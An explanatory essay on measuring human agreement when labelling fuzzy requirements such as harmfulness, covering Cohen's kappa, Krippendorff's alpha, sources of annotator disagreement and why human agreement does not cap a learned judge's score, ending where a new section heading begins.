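# Human disagreement and the limit on learned judges for requirements that cannot be stated formally

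## Fuzzy requirements, learned judges and how agreement is measured

A few lines of code can check some requirements on a language model's output, such as that a reply must be valid JSON or have fewer than 200 words. A requirement is fuzzy if people can apply it to cases but nobody has stated it as a formal, checkable rule. Two examples are that a reply must not be harmful and that a summary must be faithful to its source.

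Developers need far more verdicts on requirements that cannot be stated formally than people can supply, so they use learned judges. A judge is either a classifier trained on examples or a general-purpose language model prompted with a description of the requirement. Both kinds depend on people, whose labels developers use to build and test them. People often label the same reply differently, so assessing a judge also requires measuring how much people agree, and counting how often their labels match is not enough to do that.

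### Why "not harmful" has no formal test

A list of forbidden words cannot reliably enforce the requirement "the reply is not harmful". A reply that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well contain the words "nerve agent", and a working recipe can leave them out.

A second approach is to judge the request instead of the reply. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers other help, while another starts listing steps, so only one of the replies is harmful. The study collected 41,944 replies from seven models to about 6,000 prompts. About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious" in their source datasets, yet only 3.66% of the replies were harmful, and the prompt's label matched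 the reply's label 50.46% of the time. Most of the mismatches were "malicious" prompts that got safe replies. Definitions explain part of this, since in two of the source datasets "malicious" meant an attempt to override the system's instructions, which need not be a request for anything dangerous.

Whether a reply is safe also depends on the message it answers. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a study of the companion chatbot Replika, labelled each reply in light of the message before it, because the same wording can comfort someone with a small worry and endanger someone in a crisis. A formal rule would have to account for the whole situation and its likely consequences.

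### How a judge stands in

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, used the standard procedure. Two experts independently labelled 1,440 replies across twelve harm categories as safe or unsafe, and a third person settled their disagreements. The researchers then ran three existing safety classifiers on the same replies and counted how often each one matched the final human label. Qwen3Guard matched on 84.7%, Llama Guard 4 on 65.3% and PolyGuard on 59.0%, so the researchers made Qwen3Guard their main judge for the full benchmark, which has nearly 50,000 replies per model.

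The labels in such a test must be held out, meaning the judge's developers did not use them to train the judge or write its prompt. Otherwise a high score may only show that the judge has memorised the answers.

PolyGuard's 59.0% is only slightly better than the 57.6% a program would score by printing "safe" every time, since 57.6% of the replies were safe. PolyGuard caught only 6.7% of the unsafe ones. A count of matches depends heavily on how common each label is, which is also a problem when comparing two people's labels.

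### One item and its labels

The terms are easiest to define with an example. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one from DICES, a dataset of 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. The user says he is fine, and the chatbot replies that he doesn't have to talk to it if he doesn't want to. People judged whether that reply was unsafe for any reason, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". Questions in this dataset received 72 responses on average, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

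The item to be labelled is the reply together with its conversation, and each person who labels it is an annotator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 54 of 72 annotators answer "no", 9 "yes" and 9 "unsure". Those shares (75%, 12.5% and 12.5%) estimate the item's label distribution, which is the share of a stated population of annotators who would give each label. The population must be stated because a different one, such as Indian women over fifty, might divide differently. The majority label is the label most of the sampled annotators gave, here "no".

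A gold label is the single label that researchers treat as the correct answer for an item. It may be the majority label. In SalamahBench, the third expert supplied it when the first two disagreed. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, annotators discussed their differences until they agreed. Any of these methods would give the chatbot's reply one label and leave no record in the file of the 18 people who did not answer "no".

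*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate each of 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and kept every rating. Ratings varied most for prompts of middling to high harm. One prompt that divided people asked which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. The participants rated prompts, not replies, and the prompts were deliberately chosen to be borderline, so the ratings vary more than they would for ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues still make a fair case that a yes-or-no label is a poor record of what people think about such prompts.

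### Raw agreement and kappa

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same item the same label. In its raw form, for two annotators, it is the number of items on which they match divided by the number of items. Two people who never read the items and labelled them at random would still match on some, and Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

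kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. If annotators A and B each label half of the items harmful, then by chance both would choose "harmful" on a quarter of the items and "not harmful" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often.

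Here are 100 imaginary replies, about half of them harmful:

| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: not harmful | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 80 of the 100 replies. They would agree on 50 by chance, so they achieved 30 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

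In the next 100 replies, harm is rare:

| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A: not harmful | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Raw agreement has risen to 90%. But each annotator now labels 94% of items "not harmful", so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11.

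The reversal is explained by the replies that at least one annotator called harmful. The first table has 60 of these, and both annotators called 40 of them harmful. The second table has 11, and both annotators called only one of them harmful. Nearly all of the second pair's agreement is on replies that both considered harmless. If the purpose is to find harmful replies, the second pair is much worse, so its lower kappa is appropriate.

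When labels are rare, changing one reply in a hundred can also shift a low kappa substantially. If the one shared "harmful" in the second table became a shared "not harmful", kappa would drop to −0.05. If a shared "not harmful" became a second shared "harmful" instead, kappa would rise to 0.23. Kappa can even be zero when annotators agree on most replies. If A calls six replies harmful and B calls none harmful, they match on 94 of 100, but chance agreement is also 94%, so kappa is exactly zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason, on subsets where one annotator gave every item the dominant label.

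Statisticians have known about the effect for decades. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which reports it in ratings of legal texts, traces the name "kappa paradox" to Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990. A moderate imbalance between labels is enough to produce it. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for a range of annotator accuracies, and the curves begin to fall once one label covers more than about 60% of the items.

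### More annotators, missing labels and ordered labels

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people who label the same items, but large labelling projects seldom work that way. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of annotators and missing labels, so it can be used when fifty people each label a different handful of replies. It can also account for the order of labels, so that on a scale of "harmless", "mildly harmful" and "severely harmful", a disagreement between the two extremes counts for more than one between adjacent labels. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

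*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, treats alpha and Cohen's kappa as equivalent for two annotators with unordered labels and no missing data. They differ slightly, because alpha pools both annotators' labels to calculate chance agreement and adjusts for small samples. Alpha is 0.60 for the first table above and 0.12 for the second, so rare labels lower it just as they lower kappa.

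### Rare labels in real data

A recent dataset shows the reversal clearly with Fleiss' kappa, another extension to several annotators. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) asked three professionals per language whether exam and quiz questions were culturally sensitive, a milder fuzzy requirement than harm. All three gave the same label to 84% of 100 questions from Danish citizenship and residence tests, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.51.

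The arithmetic follows the second table. The three Danish annotators were unanimous on 84% of questions. With two labels, any other question splits them two against one, so one pair in three still matches, and pairwise agreement is 0.84 + 0.16/3, or 0.893. But 277 of the 300 labels were "sensitive", which puts chance agreement at 0.858. Agreement therefore exceeds chance by only 0.035 out of a possible 0.142, which is a kappa of about 0.25. The Norwegian annotators, whose questions were more mixed, were unanimous on just 65% and had a kappa of 0.44. The Danes thus agree better than the Norwegians by unanimity but worse by kappa.

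The same pattern appears in harm labels. The two experts in *SalamahBench* agreed on 85.83% of their safety labels, with a kappa of 0.714. They agreed more often on whether each reply was a refusal (90.83%), but with a lower kappa of 0.669. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 50% for safety and 72% for refusal.

Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 of their replies. Raw agreement was 92.57% and kappa was 0.664, which many researchers would accept without comment. One annotator called 161 replies harmful and the other 103. Given the raw agreement, these totals imply that both called the same 93 replies harmful, which is little more than half of the 171 that at least one of them did. This share may be more useful than raw agreement or kappa to someone building a harm filter, but papers seldom report it.

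Researchers disagree about what to report alongside or instead of kappa. A popular choice is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates; for the Danish questions it was 0.88. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, Gwet objects to kappa because how often people used each label is a poor guide to how often they would match by luck. But AC1 can be misleadingly high. It is 0.89 for the second table above, even though the two annotators agreed on only one harmful reply in eleven. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together, because a low alpha on skewed safety labels may reflect the skew rather than inconsistent judging. Reporting all three seems sounder, preferably with the table of counts as well. Because skew also affects kappa, annotators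 who score 0.6 on two different datasets were not necessarily equally careful.

How good a judge appears also depends on the measure of agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 prompted language models and found that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of replies, has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, accounts for only part of it. At the one-third chance agreement they cite, 85% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. Their advice to put a chance-corrected figure first is still reasonable, provided that both figures cover the same items.

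These measures don't settle how to interpret a judge's own score. In SalamahBench, Qwen3Guard matched the gold labels on 84.7% of replies, while the two experts had matched each other on 85.83% before their disagreements were resolved. Some readers will conclude that the judge is about as good as a person and has almost no room to improve. Others will point out that one person decided the gold label for every disputed reply, so a judge can be marked wrong for agreeing with the expert whose label was rejected.

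## Why people label the same item differently

The two experts in SalamahBench gave different safety labels to 204 of the 1,440 replies. Whether a learned judge could do better on those replies depends on why the experts differed. If one of them misclicked, a judge can still give the right label. If they disagree about how much risk an adult may choose to take, no label will satisfy both.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly, and it suggests fasting for a day. Two annotators then judge whether the reply is harmful. The table lists five reasons why they might disagree. Disagreement contributes to a fixed limit on learned judges if it would remain among careful annotators who knew the relevant facts and understood the question in the same way.

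| Source | Why the two annotators differ | What reduces it | Part of a fixed limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and inconsistency | One presses the wrong button, or would answer differently next week | Clearer instructions and more care; extra annotators can outvote a slip | Mostly not |
| Missing context | One pictures a healthy adult, the other a teenager with an eating disorder | Supplying the missing fact | Not if the fact is available |
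| Different weights | Both find the reply useful but slightly risky, and one cares more about the risk | Nothing, unless the instructions dictate the weights | Yes |
| Different values | One thinks adults should decide for themselves, the other that a chatbot should protect them | Nothing, unless the instructions dictate the answer | Yes |
| Vague wording | One counts any risk as harm, the other only serious injury | More precise instructions | No, though precise wording can change the requirement |

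Hiring more annotators can make the majority label more reliable, even though any two annotators will still disagree as often as before. If items have clear answers and each annotator independently mislabels 10% of them, two annotators will disagree on 18%, but the majority of five will be wrong on less than 1%. If the population is instead split 60 to 40 over values, more annotators only give a more precise estimate of the split.

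### Slips and inconsistency

Some labeling mistakes have an obvious cause. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports unusually uneven agreement in some batches of student labels, which the researchers attributed to misread guidelines. They added a warning to the crowdworkers' version of the guidelines.

Researchers can measure how inconsistent a person is by giving them the same item twice. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, did this with part of a collection of 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages, which annotators labelled negative, neutral or positive. Five of the languages had only one annotator. In the other eight, annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.739 for self-agreement and 0.613 for agreement between annotators in English, and 0.719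 and 0.367 in Bulgarian. The comparison is unreliable for one of the eight, a combined Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian dataset, because nearly all the tweets labelled twice by the same person were Croatian or Bosnian, while all those labelled by different people were Serbian.

Comparing how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other gives a rough idea of how much disagreement inconsistency can explain. Suppose every annotator has a 70% chance of calling a certain reply harmful and decides afresh each time. Two labels then match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whether they come from one person or two. If inconsistency were the only source of disagreement, people would therefore agree with each other as often as with themselves. When they agree with each other less often, the gap comes from stable differences between them.

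The English annotators repeated their own label on 78.2% of tweets and matched another annotator's on 67.5%. Their inconsistency with themselves could account for about two thirds of their disagreement with each other (21.8 points out of 32.5). For German, the share is little more than a third. Two people labelled over 90% of the German tweets. Their self-agreement alphas were 0.590 and 0.760, but alpha between annotators was only 0.344, so they were probably applying different standards. The two shares are approximate because self-agreement and agreement between annotators were measured on different tweets, and an annotator who remembers a tweet may repeat the earlier label.

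People are less likely to remember their earlier ratings after a longer gap. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people rated the same images again after five months. Their new ratings had a correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, compared with 0.673 between different people's ratings.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposed using repeat labels to distinguish sources of disagreement. If people disagree with each other but each repeats their own label, the item is probably subjective. If they also change their own labels, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling was poor. In the study, sixteen people labelled 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four tasks, including detecting offensive language, and the researchers chose them because earlier annotators had disagreed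 about them. On average, people matched their own earlier label 74.2% of the time and another person's 66.7% of the time. By the calculation above, inconsistency could explain over three quarters of the disagreement on these unusually hard items.

A test did not support the proposed diagnosis. Two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and settled their differences by discussion with a third. These labels had no significant relationship to the agreement figures. The researchers also struggled to agree on the reasons for disagreement, with agreement scores ranging from 0.47 on one task to 0.02 on another.

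Asking the same person to label an item again probably cannot show, on its own, whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from different values. Someone who has misread the instructions can be consistent, and someone with settled values may change their label on a borderline case, especially if they must pick one label when two seem reasonable. Repeat labelling is still useful for separating stable differences from unstable ones, but it is rarely reported. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers reporting self-agreement in an archive of more than 80,000 on language processing.

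Slips are the easiest kind of disagreement to remove. Developers can train annotators better, drop careless ones or discount slips statistically. Even careful annotators will sometimes waver on finely balanced items.

### Missing context

When an item leaves out a fact that matters, annotators may label it differently because they guess differently about that fact. Supplying the fact should then reduce the disagreement. For example, most people would probably call advice to fast harmful if they knew that the person asking about weight loss was fifteen and had just left treatment for anorexia.

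But more text doesn't always make people agree. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied a task in which people read one sentence and rate how likely a second is to be true given the first. They collected 50 ratings on a sliding scale for each of 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets. After removing unusable data, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

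The researchers first tested whether the disagreement was just random error. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which is what random errors around one true answer would produce. The other could use several curves if the ratings formed separate clusters. A substantial second cluster appeared in 20% of the pairs, and where the models differed, the one with more clusters usually predicted the ten unseen ratings better. New annotators therefore split in much the same way as earlier ones, so collecting more ratings would not have removed the split. In one such pair, the ratings depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster, so one answer summarizes them fairly. The 20% may be slightly low, because the researchers dropped 14 people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's,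 and some of them may have sincerely disagreed.

A second experiment varied the context. Annotators judged whether a sentence from Wikipedia implied a version of it with one word swapped for a related one. Some saw only the two words, some saw the sentences, and some saw the whole paragraph before the altered sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For instance, annotators who saw only the words mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that picnicking contradicted the text, while a smaller group stayed neutral.

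Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default readings of a bare word but draw different inferences from a detailed passage. They call the result exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to read, which would itself raise the variance. Fatigue is less likely to produce separate clusters of answers, and their measure of clustering did rise from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences. It then stayed level at 0.22 for paragraphs, so fatigue could well explain the last increase in variance. The experiment also added only the surrounding paragraph, rather than a fact chosen to settle the question. It therefore gives good reason not to assume that longer excerpts will help, but it doesn't rule out that supplying the right missing fact would.

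### Different weights on the same features

Two people can agree about a reply's attributes and still disagree about whether it is good. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to choose the better of two chatbot replies and then say which reply had more of two or three attributes. The researchers selected these for each pair from a list of 87, which includes clarity, humour and level of detail. On 21 pairs, two annotators agreed about the attributes 92.8% of the time but chose the same reply only 57.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

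In one example from the same study, 19 language models compared two replies about home workouts. All 19 judged the second reply more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer judged the first more insightful. Overall, 8 chose the first reply and 11 chose the second. The models seem to have detected the same differences but weighted them differently.

The human figures cannot show how common this is. The researchers chose the 21 pairs because language models had differed on which reply was better, so the pairs were likely to be hard for people to choose between too. They also picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, which probably raised agreement on the attributes. The percentages exclude cases where annotators abstained. Annotators gave their overall preference first, which may have influenced their answers about the attributes. The pattern reversed on two further pairs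 included as controls, where agreement was 100% on overall preference and 84.7% on attributes.

Agreement on two or three attributes also doesn't prove that the annotators split because they weighted attributes differently, since they may have differed about something nobody asked them. The language model data are more complete, because each model judged all 87 attributes. When two models had at least 20 usable attribute judgments in common and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. But Cao and colleagues counted a judgment as usable only if the model repeated it after the two replies swapped places. Without that filter, models agreed about attributes no more often than they agreed about the overall winner (76.5% and 76.7%). The idea that people weight attributes differently is plausible, and the 21 pairs illustrate it well, but how much ordinary human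 disagreement it explains is unknown.

If one annotator prefers a specific workout plan and another prefers an insightful one, more context or more annotators would not make them agree. An instruction to prefer the more specific plan would, but their labels would no longer show which plan they think is better. When annotators are asked which plan they think is better, this disagreement is therefore part of the fixed limit on learned judges.

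### Different values

The weight a person gives a consideration can depend on their values. For example, someone may worry more about risk because of what they believe people owe each other. The difference between weights and values is clearest when one annotator gives a consideration no weight at all. A better estimate of the dangers of fasting won't change the mind of someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't override an adult's choices. Philosophers call some concepts essentially contested because disputes over their proper use are of this kind.

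Most evidence for value differences comes from comparing groups. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of eight countries by Jiang and colleagues. People in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful, but their views on sexually explicit language varied greatly. The paper also cites work finding that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to call random social media comments toxic.

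A difference between groups does not always reflect a difference in values, though. Non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, according to studies by Sap and colleagues that the same paper cites. Some of them may have misunderstood the dialect. One of those studies found that prompts aimed at the problem reduced the bias without eliminating it, so at least part of the gap could be corrected. The gap that remains after such corrections is a better candidate for the fixed limit than the raw gap between groups.

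### Vague wording and stipulated rules

Better instructions should help when annotators interpret the same word differently. In the fasting example, the instructions could define whether "harmful" covers small risks to a few people. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they relied on for each item. A developer could then see whether two people applied different rules or interpreted the same rule differently.

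Training does not always bring annotators into agreement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussion. Their agreement was still too low for the labels to be a reliable basis for training a classifier. The researchers blame parts of their study design, but also think several answers could be plausible for the same item.

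Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement between annotators, but the increase is easy to misread. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own views as they would in a survey, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply someone else's rule whether or not they agree with it.

To compare the two, they showed the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people:

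| What the group received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not raise agreement. It described hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members, so people still had to decide for themselves what counts as abuse. Those given the definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as people giving their own view. Agreement was about 21 percentage points higher with the detailed guidelines, though part of that gain may have come from that group's prompt, which also asked for objective judgments and told people to disregard their feelings. The researchers had chosen posts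 on which earlier annotators were split two to one, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, where there is less disagreement to remove.

Annotators in the third group were asked only whether a post met the criteria, so they could agree on that while disagreeing about whether the post was hateful. The guidelines did not change their opinions on the second question. If the rule were "label a post hateful if it contains one of these ten words", agreement would be close to 100%, but the labels would contain almost no information about what people find hateful.

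A social media platform, for example, may still have good reason to want prescriptive labels, because it has to enforce its policy consistently. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind of labelling superior. They object to datasets whose makers never chose between the two, so that the labels are neither a survey of people's opinions nor the result of applying one rule. When annotators follow a written rule, disagreement is a sign that someone has misapplied it or that the rule needs more work, though some disagreement will always remain because no guidelines cover every case. When annotators give their own views, disagreement may be what the researcher wants to measure.

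The choice also determines what a judge's score means. Matching 93% of labels made under a detailed policy shows that a judge can apply the policy, but not that people would find 93% of its verdicts right. Differences in people's own views still put a fixed limit on how often its verdicts can match those views.

The question annotators answer can also change in less visible ways. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, annotators first labelled items on their own, and their majority label matched a language-model judge's 79% of the time. Each annotator then reviewed the items where they had disagreed with the judge, read its label and reasoning, and decided whether the label was acceptable. Agreement with the judge rose to 97%. Accepting a label is much easier than choosing it unprompted, and *DyMT-ESB* rightly warns against treating the 97% as an independent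 measure of agreement.

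## The highest score a judge can reach

The ceiling, meaning the highest score any judge could be expected to reach, is usually higher than the rate at which two people agree, as a few lines of algebra show. Many researchers have treated inter-annotator agreement as the ceiling, on the assumption that no judge could match people more often than people match each other. If two people give an item the same label 81% of the time, that assumption would imply that a judge that scores 80% has almost nothing left to learn.

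Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), quote six language-processing papers that state the belief that agreement between human annotators limits how well a machine can perform. One is by Gale, Church and Yarowsky, and another is by Resnik and Lin, who called the belief "generally agreed". None of the six cited a source for it, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either. Richie, Grover and Tsui, in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022), found the same claim in journal articles, university lectures and the slides for a well-known textbook. Their list includes a 2019 paper led by Richie.

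*On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) still treats human agreement as an upper bound for an automatic evaluator. Two of its authors checked the evaluator by hand and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.92. The paper describes the evaluator's 0.85 and 0.84 as approaching that bound.

Treating human agreement as the ceiling can lead researchers to collect new labels before they need to. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a dataset of word similarities. Its creators collected new labels partly because systems had already reached human agreement on older datasets. If agreement was not the ceiling, those datasets could have remained useful for longer.

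### Why a judge can beat the agreement between people

For a given item, let pₖ be the share of annotators who would give it label k. A judge has to give the item one label. If it gives k, it matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability pₖ. Its best answer is therefore the most common label, which matches with probability max p, the largest share.

Two randomly chosen annotators both give label k with probability pₖ × pₖ. Adding this up over all the labels gives the probability that they agree. Since no share is larger than max p:

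Σ pₖ × pₖ ≤ Σ pₖ × max p = max p

The last step works because the shares add up to 1. The two sides are equal only when everyone agrees or when people split evenly between the labels they use. Since the result holds for every item, it also holds for the average over a dataset.

In the first section's invented example, 75% of people answer "no" about the chatbot reply, 12.5% answer "yes" and 12.5% answer "unsure". A judge that answers "no" agrees with 75% of people, but two people chosen at random agree with each other only 59.4% of the time.

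The second annotator is in effect a judge who sometimes gives a minority answer. A judge that imitated people perfectly, including the way their answers vary, would match them as often as they match each other. It would score higher if it always gave the most common label. With two labels, the gain is at most 12.5 percentage points, which happens when people split 75 to 25.

### One judge against one, three and nine people

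Suppose people are unanimous on 60% of items and split 60 to 40 on the rest. The best judge gives every item its most common label.

| | Unanimous items | Split items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people match each other | 100% | 52.0% | 80.8% |
| Best judge matches one person | 100% | 60.0% | 84.0% |
| Best judge matches the majority of three | 100% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Best judge matches the majority of nine | 100% | 73.3% | 89.3% |

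The judge gives the same answers in the last three rows, but the label it has to match becomes more predictable. On a split item, one random person gives the less common label 40% of the time. A majority of three people gives that label 35.2% of the time, and a majority of nine gives it 26.7% of the time. With 101 annotators per item, the judge would score about 99%.

On every split item, 40% of people would still reject the judge's answer, so that 99% would not mean that people had come to agree with the judge.

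If there are two labels and the judge has to match one randomly chosen person, the ceiling for an agreement rate of A can be anywhere from A to (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. For 80.8% agreement, the range is 80.8% to 89.2%. The ceiling is lowest if people split evenly on every disputed item, and highest if they split in the same proportion on every item.

The effect of the panel is easy to see in real data. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, had four people and a model rate how well each of 168 images depicted a described subject, on a scale from 0 to 2. They used a weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones:

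- Pairs of people averaged 0.531.
- The judge scored between 0.532 and 0.581 against each person.
- The judge scored 0.729 against the majority of the four.

Xu and colleagues point out that the judge's 0.729 is higher than the figure for any pair of people. But most of that lead comes from comparing the judge with a group, while each person was compared with another individual. Against individuals, the judge averaged 0.556, only slightly better than the people did.

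*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) shows the same effect with a much larger panel of 80 trained annotators, who rated the speech of language learners. The average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.393, while a single annotator's correlation with the consensus was between 0.57 and 0.62, depending on the criterion. The study puts the theoretical maximum for an automatic scorer at 0.99.

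Some researchers use how closely one person matches the group as the ceiling on a judge's score. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) does this, but warns that models may exceed its estimates because the estimates are subject to error. Even a perfect estimate would not be a ceiling, because it measures how well a typical person does. In the running example, one person matches the majority of a very large panel 84% of the time, while the best judge matches it almost always.

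On SalamahBench, Qwen3Guard matched the gold labels on 84.7% of replies, while the two experts matched them on 92.9% on average. The experts' average follows from their 85.83% agreement with each other, because there were only two possible labels and whoever settled a dispute had to side with one of the experts. It is inflated, since the experts' own labels helped to decide the gold ones, but it is a better comparison for the judge's score than their agreement with each other. The judge was therefore much further from its limit than the 85.83% figure suggests.

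### Three scoring rules and their ceilings

The highest score a judge can reach depends on how it is scored. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) distinguishes three scoring rules, which give different limits for the same items.

| The judge must match | Ceiling | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | The average of max p | 84.0% |
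| The majority label of n annotators | The average chance that the best guess is the panel's majority label | 85.9% for three, 89.3% for nine |
| The full label distribution | A perfect match | Reached by reporting 60/40 on every split item |

Under the third rule, the judge reports shares instead of choosing a label, so it can be exactly right even when people disagree. Some scores still include a penalty for disagreement, even if the judge reports the shares exactly. Under cross-entropy, which Inoshita uses, the smallest possible penalty in the running example is 0.39 bits per item.

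The proof above covers only raw matching. Kappa and F1 (a score that combines the share of a judge's flags that are right with the share of true cases it finds) depend on the whole dataset, so the best answer for one item can depend on the others. This matters when labels are rare, as in a set of 1,000 replies where 40% of people would call each of 50 replies harmful and nobody would call the other 950 harmful.

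| | Raw match with one person | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 97.6% | 0.39 |
| A judge that never flags a reply | 98.0% | 0 |
| A judge that flags all 50 disputed replies | 97.0% | 0.56 |

The judge with the highest raw match is useless as a harm filter. The judge with the highest kappa matches people less often than they match each other, but it finds every reply that anyone might object to. Agreement between people does not set the limit under either measure. A developer building a harm filter should decide which errors matter before asking how close a judge is to its limit.

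### Judges that have beaten human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen looked for real systems that had scored higher than human agreement. Their search service screened about 100 papers and kept the 6 that discussed such a system. These papers covered 20 systems, with tasks that included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in court testimony. The median human agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

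One sound counterexample would have been enough to disprove the belief that no system could do this. The 20 cases do not show how common the result is, because the search selected for it. Some are also weak evidence. Most of the papers reported the system's performance as F1, which is comparable with kappa only when chance agreement is close to zero. In the study of court testimony, people detected lies only slightly better than chance, so beating their agreement was not much of an achievement.

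Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results are not just noise, because systems scored higher on tasks where people agreed more. I would expect that correlation even if some systems had beaten human agreement by luck, so the algebra is a better reason to accept their conclusion.

 Simulations avoid these problems because the researcher controls how people label.

Richie and colleagues simulated two annotators who labelled each item positive or negative. Each item had a number, x, drawn from a bell curve, and each annotator independently chose "positive" with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The researchers trained a simple classifier on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator, and tested it on 100 new items labelled by both. Over 100 runs, the classifier averaged an F1 of 0.67 and a kappa of about 0.35 against the annotators, who averaged 0.58 and about 0.16 against each other.

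The derivation predicts these results closely. For this set-up, it gives a ceiling of 67.5% (kappa 0.35) and an agreement rate of 58.7% (kappa 0.17). The classifier therefore did about as well as any classifier could, even though it learned entirely from inconsistent labels.

A system trained on one person's labels can become more accurate than that person because it can average out random errors, but it will learn any consistent misunderstanding of the guidelines. Ngai and Yarowsky described a stricter limit. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, they had seven students mark noun phrases, compared the results with a gold standard, and described each student's score as effectively an upper bound for any system trained on that student's labels.

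Graded scores follow the same pattern. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) treats each person's score for an essay as a true score plus random error. The highest correlation a judge can reach with the average of several people's scores is then the square root of that average's reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from true scores. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, agreement between two people averaged 0.501 on a weighted kappa, but the estimated ceiling was 0.816.

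Uto's baseline model scored 0.538 on those essays, above the agreement between people but below 0.577, his estimate of how well one person would match the two-person average. The model therefore had not outperformed a human scorer. Uto cautions that the true ceiling may be lower than his estimate if annotators share the same biases.

Very low agreement is still a warning sign. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 between human annotators and concludes that this "caps everything". But every model scored slightly above 0.17 against the expert annotator, so the cap is not literal. The plan to redesign the labels before scoring more judges is still sensible, because people who agree so little may be answering different questions.

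### When the judge knows less than the annotators

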